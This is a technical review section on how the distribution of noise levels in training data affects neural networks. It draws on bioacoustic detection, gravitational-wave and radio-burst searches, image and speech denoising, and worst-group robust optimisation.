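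Mixing noise levels also mixes easy examples with hard ones, and the two may not be equally useful. Rouch, Ducrettet and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic evaluation of a neural network*, tested this with a small network that detects the calls of the rock ptarmigan, a mountain and Arctic bird. They trained it on about 23,000 sound samples containing calls and many more without. They then mixed clear calls with recorded noise at SNRs from −30 to 10 dB and measured how often the network detected the calls.

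This showed which SNRs were easy, borderline or hopeless for that network. They then trained three new versions, each with 4,644 extra calls from one of these ranges. The table's last column gives the SNR at which each version detects half of the calls, so lower is better.

| Extra training calls | SNR of the extra calls | Share the first network detected | SNR for 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
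| None | | | −10.3 dB |
| Easy | 0 to 10 dB | over 99% | −10.6 dB |
| Borderline | −16 to −6 dB | 12 to 88% | −11.7 dB |
| Hopeless | −36 to −26 dB | under 1% | −10.2 dB |

Only the borderline calls made a clear difference. By Rouch and colleagues' simplified model of how sound spreads, the gain of 1.4 dB makes the area in which a recorder can detect half of the calls about 38% larger. This improvement barely changed the usual scores on ordinary test recordings.

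The network seems to have learned almost nothing from the hopeless calls. They made up 16.7% of the training calls in that version, and the trained network missed 17.1% of its training calls, apparently the hopeless ones and few others. Recall on the test recordings fell only modestly, from 96.6% to 95.7%.

At least some of the faintest third of the Kerguelen calls must be useful for training, because training on them gave the best score on faint test calls. But others are probably too faint to learn from, and they take places in the mixed set that could go to borderline calls. Choosing training examples by how difficult they are for a first detector, as Rouch and colleagues did, might work better than taking a third of the calls from each band.

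SNR alone is only a rough guide to that difficulty. The ptarmigan network trained with borderline calls detected half of the calls at −8.9 dB in rain, −15.9 dB in wind and −20.9 dB among the sounds of other animals, mostly birds, a range of 12 dB for the same network and kind of call. An SNR band can therefore contain both easy and hopeless examples if the type of noise varies, as it does in a year of recordings at sea.

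## Gravitational waves and fast radio bursts: learning from faint or strong signals

Physicists can calculate in advance the shape of the gravitational waves that black-hole mergers produce. Most of the signals that reach Earth are faint. In simulated noise, networks trained on faint signals also detect strong ones, while networks trained only on strong signals miss many faint ones. Training on a mixture of SNRs has little advantage in this case over training on one well-chosen low SNR. The pattern seems to be different for fast radio bursts, which are millisecond flashes of radio waves mostly from distant galaxies. A network trained to recognise their shapes did worse on strong bursts after training on the faintest ones.

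### A faint signal of known shape

For heavy black holes, the part of a merger that the LIGO detectors can pick up lasts about a second. The classifier labels a short recording as containing a signal or only noise. The SNR varies mainly because the signal gets weaker with distance, not because the noise changes.

Gravitational-wave researchers don't give the SNR in decibels. They first whiten the recording, which makes the noise equally strong at all frequencies. If the noise then has a standard deviation of 1 and the signal has the values hᵢ,

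SNR = √(Σᵢ hᵢ²)

Conventional searches can easily detect most signals above an SNR of about 8. In a recording of 2,048 samples, an SNR of 8 means that the average signal power is 8²/2,048, or about 3%, of the noise power, which is −15 dB in the units used for speech and radio.

Doubling the distance to a merger halves its SNR. If mergers are spread evenly through space, seven eighths of those above SNR 8 are below SNR 16, so a search that is only good at strong signals misses most of the mergers it could find.

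The standard method is matched filtering, which multiplies the recording by a calculated signal, called a template, and adds up the result. Chatterjee, Petulante and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast and Scalable Transformer Pipeline for Binary Black Hole Detection*, note that this is the best possible method for a known signal in steady Gaussian noise. Real searches need many templates because nobody knows the masses in advance. Real detectors also produce short bursts of interference called glitches. Neural networks are attractive mainly because they are fast once trained.

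### Fifteen ways to choose the training SNRs

Two early groups disagreed about whether a network should start with strong signals and move to fainter ones. *Training Strategies for Deep Learning Gravitational-Wave Searches* (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a network of six convolutional and three fully connected layers. It compared five fixed choices of SNR with ten schedules that began at SNRs of 90 to 100 and gradually fell to about 5. The schedules differed in the size of each step and in what triggered it, such as reaching 95% accuracy or completing five passes over the data.

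Every network trained on the same number of recordings, 100,000 with a signal and 100,000 with only noise. Schäfer and colleagues trained 50 networks for each of the 15 choices, so lucky starting weights are unlikely to explain the result.

Their main score, efficiency, is the share of signals detected when the threshold lets through one noise recording in 10,000. They set the threshold with 400,000 noise recordings and measured efficiency at SNRs from 3 to 30.

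| Training SNR | Efficiency at SNR 9 | SNR needed to detect every signal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 only | 94% | about 12 |
| 5 to 15 | 90–94% | about 12 |
| 5 to 100 | 90% | about 12 |
| Falling from 90–100 (ten schedules) | 90–94% | about 12 |
| 15 only | lower | 15 |
| 30 only | lower | 21 |

The network trained only at SNR 8 did at least as well at SNR 9 as any of the mixtures, and it still found every signal at SNR 30, nearly four times its training level. Training only at SNR 15 or 30 was clearly worse. So a single level was enough, but it had to be low. Training on the whole range from 5 to 100 did at most 4 points worse than the best single level, even though only about a tenth of its signals were below SNR 15. That seems a small loss for somebody unsure which level to pick.

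At SNR 6, efficiency ranged from 24% for the 5-to-100 mixture to 33% for one of the falling schedules. That schedule lowered both ends of its SNR range by 10% at a time, so by the end all its training signals had SNRs of roughly 5 to 6. Its small advantage may just be the usual benefit of training near the test SNR.

The order of the SNRs mostly affected how long training took. Some schedules lowered the SNR by 10% only after six passes without improvement, so they needed at least 160 passes to reach the faintest signals. Networks trained on these schedules were still learning after 200 passes, but they caught up when Schäfer and colleagues trained them for 400. In the speech experiments, however, changing the order improved accuracy on either quiet or noisy recordings at the expense of the other.

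Schäfer and colleagues concluded that adding strong signals to the training data is not worthwhile and recommended training on a fixed range of low SNRs. Their results support this for signals up to SNR 30, the strongest in the efficiency tests. In a separate test on a month of simulated recordings, networks trained with most of the schedules kept at least 91.5% of the sensitivity of matched filtering, even with a limit of one false alarm a month.

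### Why faint signals can teach a network about strong ones

Suppose the shape of the signal is known exactly. Let u be the template, scaled so that Σᵢ uᵢ² = 1, let d be the recording and let ρ be the SNR. Matched filtering computes

s = Σᵢ dᵢuᵢ

which is ρ plus a standard Gaussian random number if the signal is present, and only the random number if it isn't. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities is

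ρs − ρ²/2

This rises with s for every positive ρ, so the same ranking of recordings is best whether the signals are faint or strong. The threshold on s depends only on how many false alarms are acceptable. A network that has learned the template from faint signals therefore doesn't need to learn anything new for strong ones, much as the threshold of 0 in the two-class example was best at every noise level.

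When the masses are unknown, many templates are possible, and the best rule averages exp(ρs) over them. This average depends on ρ, but at SNR 8 a template whose s is larger by 1 already gets about 3,000 times the weight. The best-fitting template therefore dominates the average, and the rule changes little as the signal gets stronger.

By this argument, a network trained on strong signals could learn the same rule, but it can detect them without that rule. Suppose it only measured the total power of the recording. The sum of 2,048 squared noise values averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. A signal adds ρ² to this sum on average, which is 900 at SNR 30 but only 64 at SNR 8. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, this simpler rule would detect essentially every signal at SNR 30 and 99% at SNR 21, but fewer than 1% at SNR 9.

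A network can therefore do well in training at SNR 30 without learning the template. The actual network trained at that level also needed an SNR of 21 to detect every signal. This may be a coincidence, since nobody has shown that the network relied on total power, but some shortcut of this kind would explain why transfer works in only one direction.

### Signals too faint to learn from

The advice to train on faint signals applies only down to a certain SNR. Nagarajan and Messenger (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem*, point out that a signal far below the detection threshold is effectively noise with the wrong label. They set their minimum SNR at 5, as Schäfer and colleagues had done. Radio networks learned almost nothing from training below −10 dB, which for their short recordings is also an SNR of about 5 on this scale.

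A network may be unable to start learning from weak signals, even ones it could eventually detect. *Deep-Learning Continuous Gravitational Waves* (2020) describes a search for the steady waves that spinning neutron stars might emit. Training began with signals 1.75 times as strong as the final ones and reached the final strength after 15 passes. Without the stronger signals at the start, the network "was unable to learn at all". After training at the single final strength, the network's detection rate rose with signal strength much as it does for matched filtering.

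These signals lasted at least 100,000 seconds, more than a day, instead of one second. At the same total SNR, each part of the signal is then much weaker, and there are many more possible shapes to learn. That probably explains why training had to start with stronger signals here but not for black-hole mergers, although the paper suggests that the network's large number of parameters may be the reason. *Gravitational-wave background detection using machine learning* (2025) also reports that ordinary training was insufficient for very faint signals, and it too starts with stronger ones.

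Transfer to strong signals can also fail. *Detection of gravitational-wave signals from binary neutron star mergers using machine learning* (2020) trained a network on SNRs from 8 to 15 and mentions its "deficiencies" on loud signals. The network also had to estimate the SNR. A template stays valid for a stronger signal, but the correct SNR estimate is then outside the training range, so SNR estimation is harder to transfer.

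### Real noise and recent searches

Schäfer and colleagues used simulated Gaussian noise. Tiki and Huerta (2025), in *A Practical Study of Lightweight Neural Gravitational-Wave Detection in Real LIGO Noise*, compared eight training schedules using real noise, which contains glitches. Each schedule drew signals from a high and a low SNR range, mostly from the high range at first and then increasingly from the low one. Tiki and Huerta tested the networks on eight real events from August 2019. They set each network's threshold to the lowest value that gave no false alarms in their noise recordings.

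| Low range | High range | Versions tested | Events detected, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 | 10 to 25 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 to 7 | 7 to 13 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 to 10 | 7 to 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 to 15 | 10 to 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 to 15 | 10 to 15 | 1 | 1 |

The schedules differ by one or two events, and each had one training run, so this table is weak evidence by itself. But the last two schedules were also among the worst in a larger test with simulated signals in real noise. In that test the 2-to-7 range was unreliable, and its results depended heavily on how many noise-only recordings the training set contained. Tiki and Huerta chose the schedule in the first row. None of the eight schedules left out strong signals altogether, so the experiment doesn't contradict Schäfer and colleagues' advice.

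The best networks detected three events, with SNRs of about 25, 17 and 10. The networks trained without faint signals must have missed at least two of these, even though their training data included signals of similar strength. This was probably because they hadn't learned to separate signals from real noise sharply enough to avoid false alarms, rather than because the events were too faint.

This seems to conflict with *Early warning of coalescing neutron-star and neutron-star-black-hole binaries from nonstationary noise background* (2021), which says that training on faint signals typically raises the false-alarm rate. Both can be true, because a network trained on faint signals may be more likely to report a signal at any given threshold, but still detect more of them once the threshold is raised to bring false alarms back down.

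Two other recent searches also train on signals down to SNR 5:

- Nagarajan and Messenger use SNRs from 5 to at least 15, with more faint signals than strong ones. They argue that a change in SNR only rescales the signal, so a few strong examples are enough to learn it, and report that drawing SNRs evenly biased the network against faint signals. Their search found 11.2% more signals than a standard matched-filter search at one false alarm a month, though they had changed many other things too.
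- Yamamoto, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid algorithm combining matched filtering and convolutional neural networks*, start with SNRs from 15 to 40 and lower the minimum in four steps to 5, keeping the strong signals throughout. Their network receives the output of 256 matched filters instead of the raw recording.

### The shapes of fast radio bursts

In *Frabjous*, Kumar, Mahabal and Tendulkar (2025) wanted to sort fast radio bursts by shape so that astronomers could quickly point other telescopes at unusual ones. The input is a 256 × 256 pixel image with time on one axis and radio frequency on the other. The five classes are single bursts with a wide, medium or narrow range of frequencies, multiple bursts with similar frequencies, and multiple bursts that drift downwards in frequency.

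There were too few real examples of most shapes, so Kumar and colleagues simulated bursts in Gaussian noise at SNRs of 15, 25, 35, 50 and 100. Their SNR is the burst's total signal divided by σ√w, where σ is the noise in each time step and w is the burst's duration. It isn't in decibels either. They left out fainter bursts because even people can hardly see a burst's shape below an SNR of 15.

They first trained networks to tell two classes apart using a single SNR. Training at an SNR of 15 greatly improved performance at 15 but harmed it at 50 and 100. Training at about 25 or 35 gave the best results overall. This led them to mix all five SNRs, first equally and then with shares of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, favouring either the strong or the faint bursts. The equal mixture or the one with more faint bursts usually worked better than the one with more strong bursts.

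Kumar and colleagues don't report accuracies for the single-SNR networks or how many training examples each one had. It therefore isn't clear whether the networks had equal training budgets, or how much mixing SNRs improved accuracy over training at 25 or 35 alone. With mixed SNRs, most of the pairwise networks exceeded 90% accuracy on simulated bursts, and all of them exceeded 95% after further tuning.

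A single network for all five classes was trained on simulated bursts and half of a catalogue of real ones. It was about 73% accurate on simulated bursts and 55% accurate on the other half of the catalogue. Always choosing the most common class would score about 50% on real bursts, since 270 of the 535 belong to it. Kumar and colleagues instead compare the 55% with the 20% expected from random guessing. Mixing SNRs didn't solve the larger problem, that simulated bursts differ from real ones.

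The poor transfer from faint to strong bursts probably has to do with the task. A detector only has to notice that some template fits, while a shape classifier may depend on details that appear only at high SNR. In a simulated multiple burst, for instance, a later component could be a fifth as strong as the first. In a faint picture, that component may disappear into the noise, so the network learns to manage without it and may rely on the overall width instead. It then has no experience with the clearest evidence in a strong picture. (Kumar and colleagues removed some faint examples by hand because their components had merged.)

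The amount of data may also matter. The early pairwise experiments used about 2,000 simulated bursts, compared with the 200,000 recordings of Schäfer and colleagues, and a network can easily fit the particular noise in so few pictures. Repeating the training at SNR 15 with many more bursts and fresh noise would show how much of the failure on strong bursts remains.

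## Image denoising: how to divide training examples among noise levels

This section covers denoisers, which output a cleaned image instead of a class, because denoising research has the clearest theory of how to divide training examples among noise levels. Most experiments with classifiers give every level an equal share. With equal shares, a denoiser falls furthest behind one trained only at that level on the least noisy images, and moving most of the examples to those low noise levels closes most of the gap. For classifiers, the same method can favour either end of the noise range.

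### Average error and the gap to a specialist

Gnanasambandam and Chan (2020), in *One Size Fits All*, start from the error at each noise level. Let R(f, σ) be the average squared error of a denoiser f on images with noise level σ. Let R*(σ) be the error of a specialist, the best denoiser of the same design for that level. The gap is

gap(σ) = R(f, σ) − R*(σ)

Training minimises the average of R(f, σ) over the level distribution. If training and test levels have the same distribution, this is also the average test error, so in principle no other training distribution can do better on average. But a network with a low average error can still be much worse than the specialist at one level. Very noisy images have large errors even with the best denoiser, so they contribute most of the average. Gnanasambandam explains in *Training one deep neural network for all noise levels* (Purdue University,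 2020) that a network trained with equal shares of each level therefore tends to end up close to the specialists at high noise and far from them at low noise.

Gnanasambandam and Chan state two alternative goals:

- Cap the gap: minimise the average test error, on condition that the gap is at most ε at every level.
- Equalise the gap: minimise the largest gap, whatever the test distribution is.

They suggest solving the equal-gap problem first, because its solution gives the smallest cap that a denoiser of that design can meet. Someone who roughly knows the test noise levels can then choose a looser cap and get a lower average error.

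### Moving examples to the levels with large gaps

The algorithm for the equal-gap problem works as follows:

1. Train a specialist at each level and record its error.
2. Train one denoiser with some starting distribution, such as equal shares.
3. Measure its gap at each level.
4. Give a larger share to levels with large gaps and a smaller share to the others.
5. Continue training with the new shares, and repeat from step 3 until the gaps settle.

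A simple form of step 4 is

new share = old share + step size × (gap − average gap)

(The paper instead adds step size × gap and rescales the shares to sum to 1. Taken literally, that update settles where the gaps are proportional to the shares, which isn't quite the same as equal gaps.)

For the capped problem, each noise level's training weight is its share of the test distribution plus an extra amount. The extra amount grows while the gap exceeds ε and shrinks towards zero when it doesn't.

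In practice, Gnanasambandam and Chan group the noise levels into bands and train for only 10 to 50 passes between updates. Step 1 probably takes the most computation, since producing one denoiser for all levels requires training all the specialists first.

### A denoiser with one adjustable number

The linear case shows how the shares affect the result. The signal is a single number y, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The denoiser receives x = y + σε and outputs a·x, so training only has to find a. The average squared error is

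R = (1 − a)²s² + a²σ²

A small a removes much of the signal, and a large a leaves much of the noise. Averaging over the training levels and minimising gives

a = s² / (s² + mean σ²)

The trained denoiser depends on the mixture only through its mean noise power, so training on any mixture is equivalent to training at its root-mean-square noise level. This equivalence is exact at any noise level, whereas it was approximate in the small-noise argument. If a* is the specialist's coefficient at level σ, the gap between a denoiser with coefficient a and the specialist is (s² + σ²)(a − a*)².

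With s = 10 and two noise levels, σ = 5 and σ = 20, the specialists have coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 and errors of 20 and 80, respectively. The table gives the error of a denoiser trained on both levels, with the gap in brackets.

| Share of examples at σ = 5 | a | Error at σ = 5 | Error at σ = 20 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | 48.8 (28.8) | 87.2 (7.2) | 68.0 |
| 67% | 0.40 | 40.0 (20.0) | 100.0 (20.0) | 70.0 |
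| 80% | 0.50 | 31.3 (11.3) | 125.0 (45.0) | 78.1 |

When the training examples are split equally between the two noise levels, the gap is four times as large at the lower level (σ = 5) as at the higher one. Starting from this equal split with a step size of 0.01, the algorithm raises the share at σ = 5 to 61%, then 65%, then 67%, at which point the gaps are equal. This lowers the largest gap from 28.8 to 20 but raises the average error by 2.

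What counts as an equal gap depends on the scale, though. Researchers usually report denoising results as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR),

PSNR in dB = 10 log₁₀(peak brightness² / average squared error)

where higher is better. On this scale the gap depends on the ratio of the two errors instead of their difference. With 67% of the examples at σ = 5, the denoiser has twice the specialist's error there, a gap of 3.0 dB, but only 1.25 times the specialist's error at σ = 20, a gap of 1.0 dB. Equalising the gaps in decibels takes 80% of the examples at σ = 5, which makes both errors 1.56 times the specialist's. Measuring in decibels therefore pushes the distribution further towards low noise.

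This denoiser can't have the same gap at every level in a continuous range, because its gap is always zero at the root-mean-square level of its training set. So the method equalises only the largest gaps, which are at the two ends of the range.

### A network trained on noise from 0 to 100

Gnanasambandam and Chan tested the method on DnCNN, a 20-layer denoising network, with σ from 0 to 100 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They divided the range into ten bands and drew fresh noise during training. They used squared error as the training loss but measured the gaps in PSNR. This table shows the PSNR in decibels for five of the ten bands, with each band's share of the training examples in brackets.

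| Noise band (σ) | Specialist | Equal shares | Gap capped at 0.4 dB | Equal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 38.04 | 37.24 (10%) | 37.64 (32.7%) | 37.86 (81.3%) |
| 10–20 | 31.73 | 31.41 (10%) | 31.46 (12.0%) | 31.54 (7.6%) |
| 20–30 | 29.23 | 29.04 (10%) | 29.03 (9.4%) | 29.06 (3.4%) |
| 40–50 | 26.66 | 26.58 (10%) | 26.56 (6.8%) | 26.53 (1.3%) |
| 90–100 | 23.84 | 23.84 (10%) | 23.80 (6.1%) | 23.70 (0.8%) |

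With equal shares, the network matches the specialist in the noisiest band but falls 0.80 dB short in the quietest (about 20% more squared error). The equal-gap solution falls 0.12 to 0.19 dB short in every band. It puts less than 1% of the training examples in the noisiest band and falls only 0.14 dB short there, so a network evidently needs few very noisy examples when it also learns from less noisy ones.

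Averaged over the ten bands, the equal-gap network has a slightly higher PSNR than the equal-share network, 27.58 dB against 27.56. This is consistent with the theory, because equal shares minimise the average squared error, not the average PSNR. Compared with the equal-share network, the equal-gap network has a higher squared error in the noisiest band and a lower one in the quietest, and the increase is about five times the decrease. Whether the new distribution improves the average therefore depends on whether PSNR or squared error is averaged.

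Gnanasambandam and Chan stress that equal gaps aren't always better. A network for photographs taken in the dark should be trained with more weight on high noise, and if the test noise is certain to have one level, all the training examples should have that level. The capped version is useful when the test levels can only be guessed. In one test, they assumed that σ would lie between 30 and 50. A network trained only on that range could do badly at the extremes of the full range. The capped version did slightly worse between 30 and 50 but much better at the extremes.

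### The "80-20" rule

Gnanasambandam and Chan offer an "80-20" rule for getting roughly equal gaps without running the algorithm. It gives most of the examples to weak noise and a few to strong noise. For σ from 0 to 50, they put 70% of the examples in the lowest band and 15%, 8%, 5% and 2% in the next four. The gaps were reasonably even on all three denoising networks they tried (DnCNN, REDNet and FFDNet), though the best percentages vary somewhat with the network.

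This distribution looks much less lopsided on a decibel scale. If the levels run from σ = 1 to σ = 50 and every decibel gets an equal share of the training examples, the same five bands get 59%, 18%, 10%, 7% and 6%. (The lower limit has to be above zero, and reducing it would put even more examples in the first band.) Drawing noise levels evenly in decibels instead of in σ, as speech and radio researchers often do, might therefore produce much of the rule's effect. Gnanasambandam and Chan didn't make this comparison, though it would be easy to run.

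An earlier method moves the examples in the opposite direction. Gao and Grauman (2016), in *On-Demand Learning for Deep Image Restoration*, measured the PSNR at each of five levels after every pass over the data and set

share of a level = (1/PSNR at that level) / (sum of 1/PSNR over all levels)

This division gives more examples to the noisiest images because they have the lowest PSNR. On photographs of faces, the average PSNR was 26.48 dB, compared with 26.38 dB when the same number of training examples was divided equally among noise levels. On photographs of scenes, it was 25.80 dB, compared with 25.69 dB for the equal division.

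The two methods conflict less than they seem to. With PSNRs like those of DnCNN, the rule of Gao and Grauman would stay close to equal shares, giving about 16% of the examples to the quietest fifth of the range and 23% to the noisiest. The rule also depends on the PSNR itself, not on how much better a specialist could do. A low PSNR in strong noise may leave little room for improvement, as it did for DnCNN. It is less clear why the small shift towards noisy images raised the average, especially since Gao and Grauman write that high noise levels dominate training when the shares are equal.

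In their experiments, training on one noise level at a time also gave worse results. When training moved from low to high noise and dropped the earlier levels, the average PSNR on faces was 24.74 dB. In the reverse order it was 21.19 dB, because the network became specialised in the last level it had trained on. When the earlier levels were kept, both orders reached about 26.3 dB.

### How much a wide range costs in speech enhancement

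Speech enhancement is the same task with sound, and there, training on a wide range of noise levels can reduce performance very little. Kolbæk (2018), in *Single-Microphone Speech Enhancement and Separation Using Deep Learning*, trained networks to clean up one woman's speech in steady noise with the frequency profile of speech. One network trained only at −5 dB, and seven others trained on progressively wider ranges, the widest being −15 to 20 dB. All eight trained on the same number of noisy recordings, 24,010.

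The table compares the −5 dB specialist with the network trained on the widest range. STOI estimates how intelligible speech is, with a maximum of 1, and PESQ estimates its quality on a scale from 1 to 4.5. The figures are improvements over the unprocessed speech.

| Test SNR | STOI, specialist | STOI, widest range | PESQ, specialist | PESQ, widest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 dB | 0.016 | 0.072 | −0.044 | −0.032 |
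| −5 dB | 0.219 | 0.210 | 0.198 | 0.187 |
| 0 dB | 0.180 | 0.181 | 0.457 | 0.405 |
| 20 dB | −0.010 | 0.023 | 0.130 | 0.848 |

At −5 dB, the wide-range network keeps 96% of the specialist's gain in intelligibility, although only about 3% of its training recordings were at that level. Its disadvantage in quality is larger at 0 dB, where the specialist does better even though it never trained at that level. On nearly clean speech, the specialist slightly reduces intelligibility, while the wide-range network improves it. Results in babble were similar at −5 dB, but the network trained on the widest range had no disadvantage in quality at 0 dB.

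Kolbæk sampled the SNRs uniformly in decibels, which gives weak noise more training examples than sampling uniformly in σ would. This may partly explain why training on the wide range reduced performance so little. But the experiment had a specialist at only one noise level, so we can't tell whether the gap between the specialist and the wide-range model would be the same at other levels.

### Choosing a denoiser without naming the noise

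Another way to avoid a compromise is to keep several denoisers and choose one for each image. The radio receivers that select a specialist by its SNR must first estimate the noise level. In *Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification*, Nocerino, Colantoni and colleagues (2026) found that they could choose a denoiser without identifying the noise. They described each noisy image by 13 statistics, such as the strength of the noise and how it varies across the image. They then looked up the most similar image in a reference collection and used the denoiser that worked best for that image's kind of noise.

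The most similar image had the same best denoiser in 83 to 89% of cases, but the same kind and level of noise in only 60%. Misidentifying the noise is often harmless because one denoiser can be best for several noise conditions. By chance, though, the best denoisers would have matched in 65 to 69% of cases.

Choosing a denoiser this way beat the best single denoiser by 1.0 to 1.6 dB in three of four sets of denoisers, when tested on kinds and levels of noise missing from the reference collection. Much of that gain came from unusual noise types, such as stripes and impulse noise, where using the right denoiser makes a very large difference. On additive noise, choosing this way sometimes did worse than always using the same denoiser. These results therefore support choosing by noise type more than by noise level.

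The method also had trouble with mild noise. It achieved about half to three quarters of the possible improvement at unseen levels between or above those in the reference collection, but only a quarter to a third at levels below them. Mild noise is hard to tell apart from the picture's content, and the nearest reference had stronger noise, so the chosen denoiser removed too much detail. Nocerino and colleagues recommend including the mildest noise that a user expects. Like the denoising results, this suggests that the mild end of the range needs deliberate attention.

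### Equal gaps for classifiers

The algorithm is guaranteed to find the best solution under two conditions. First, the loss must be convex in the network's output, meaning that the loss of an average of two outputs is never more than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy satisfies this, but the error rate doesn't. Second, the set of possible networks must be convex, meaning that the average of any two networks' outputs is also the output of a network in the set. Linear models satisfy this, but deep networks generally don't. For deep networks, Gnanasambandam and Chan prove only that the algorithm solves a relaxed version of the problem. The DnCNN results suggest that solving the relaxed version can be good enough.

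The 80-20 rule may also favor the wrong noise level for a classifier. In the threshold problem, dividing the training examples equally between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 gave gaps of 0.2 and 2.4 points of error, respectively. Making the gaps equal takes 23% of the examples at σ = 0.5 and 77% at σ = 2, which moves the threshold from 1.17 to 1.33 and leaves both gaps at about 1.7 points. The low-noise examples dominate training here, unlike in the linear denoiser, where the high-noise examples did.

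Real classifiers train on cross-entropy, which gives noisy examples more influence than a count of errors would. For example, at x = 1.5, a classifier tuned to σ = 0.5 is confident of class B, which is wrong more often than not when σ = 2. Its average cross-entropy on those σ = 2 inputs would be 1.8, compared with 0.7 for a classifier that gave each class 50%. The best distribution for a given classifier could therefore favor either low or high noise levels, and we would have to measure the gaps to find out which.

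The closest established method for classifiers is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), or worst-group training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into known groups and minimise

the largest, over all groups, of the average loss in that group

Worst-group training with each noise level as a group resembles the equal-gap problem but leaves out the specialist's loss. This is a serious omission because the noisiest level usually has the highest loss regardless of the network. For the linear denoiser, worst-group training would use only the examples at σ = 20, and the error at σ = 5 would be 65, compared with 20 for the specialist. In the threshold problem, minimising the worst error rate also means training only at σ = 2, which did very badly at σ = 0.5.

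*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) makes the same objection in general terms and proposes subtracting the lowest possible loss in each group, as the equal-gap method does. It also gives an example in which subtraction leads to a worse choice. Suppose one model is perfect on group 1 but useless on group 2. Of two other models, the first has a loss of 0.5 on group 1 and 0.9 on group 2, while the second has a loss very slightly above 0.5 on group 1 and 0.4 on group 2. Subtraction favours the first of these two because the largest gap is on group 1, where it does slightly better, although the second is far better on group 2. Something similar could happen if a specialist at one noise level achieved a loss that no network covering the whole range could approach.

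Subtraction also requires knowing each group's lowest loss. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, estimate it during training by training a separate model for each group alongside the shared one. Ten noise levels would mean training eleven models at once. Their proof that this works efficiently assumes convex losses, so it doesn't cover deep networks either.

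Worst-group training may also fail to help when a network can memorise its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the rarest group. Ordinary and worst-group training both scored 41.1% on the worst group, because the loss on every training group was already close to zero and there was nothing left to rebalance. When they stopped training early, worst-group training reached 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%. Average accuracy was about 3 points lower with worst-group training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports that the method improves accuracy on small groups but sometimes reduces it on large ones. When the groups are noise levels, drawing fresh noise on every pass should make memorisation harder.

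Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization*, tested worst-group training with noise severities as the groups. They made training sets from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 30-class version of ImageNet, with six severities whose shares followed a Poisson distribution with mean 1. About 37% of the pictures were clean and 0.3% had the strongest noise, which is roughly 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.

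Huang and colleagues found that after ordinary worst-group training, small changes to the network's weights sharply raised the loss on the few very noisy pictures. They added a penalty on this sensitivity for the worst group and report large improvements in accuracy on severe noise. They deliberately made noisy pictures scarce to imitate data collected in the real world. But someone who adds noise by computer can make as many noisy versions as needed, although they would still come from the same photographs.

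Their method also uses the raw loss without subtracting a specialist's loss, so it doesn't test equal gaps. A direct test would be to train a specialist classifier at each noise level, then compare classifiers trained with equal shares in σ, equal shares per decibel and the equal-gap distribution, keeping the network and number of examples the same.
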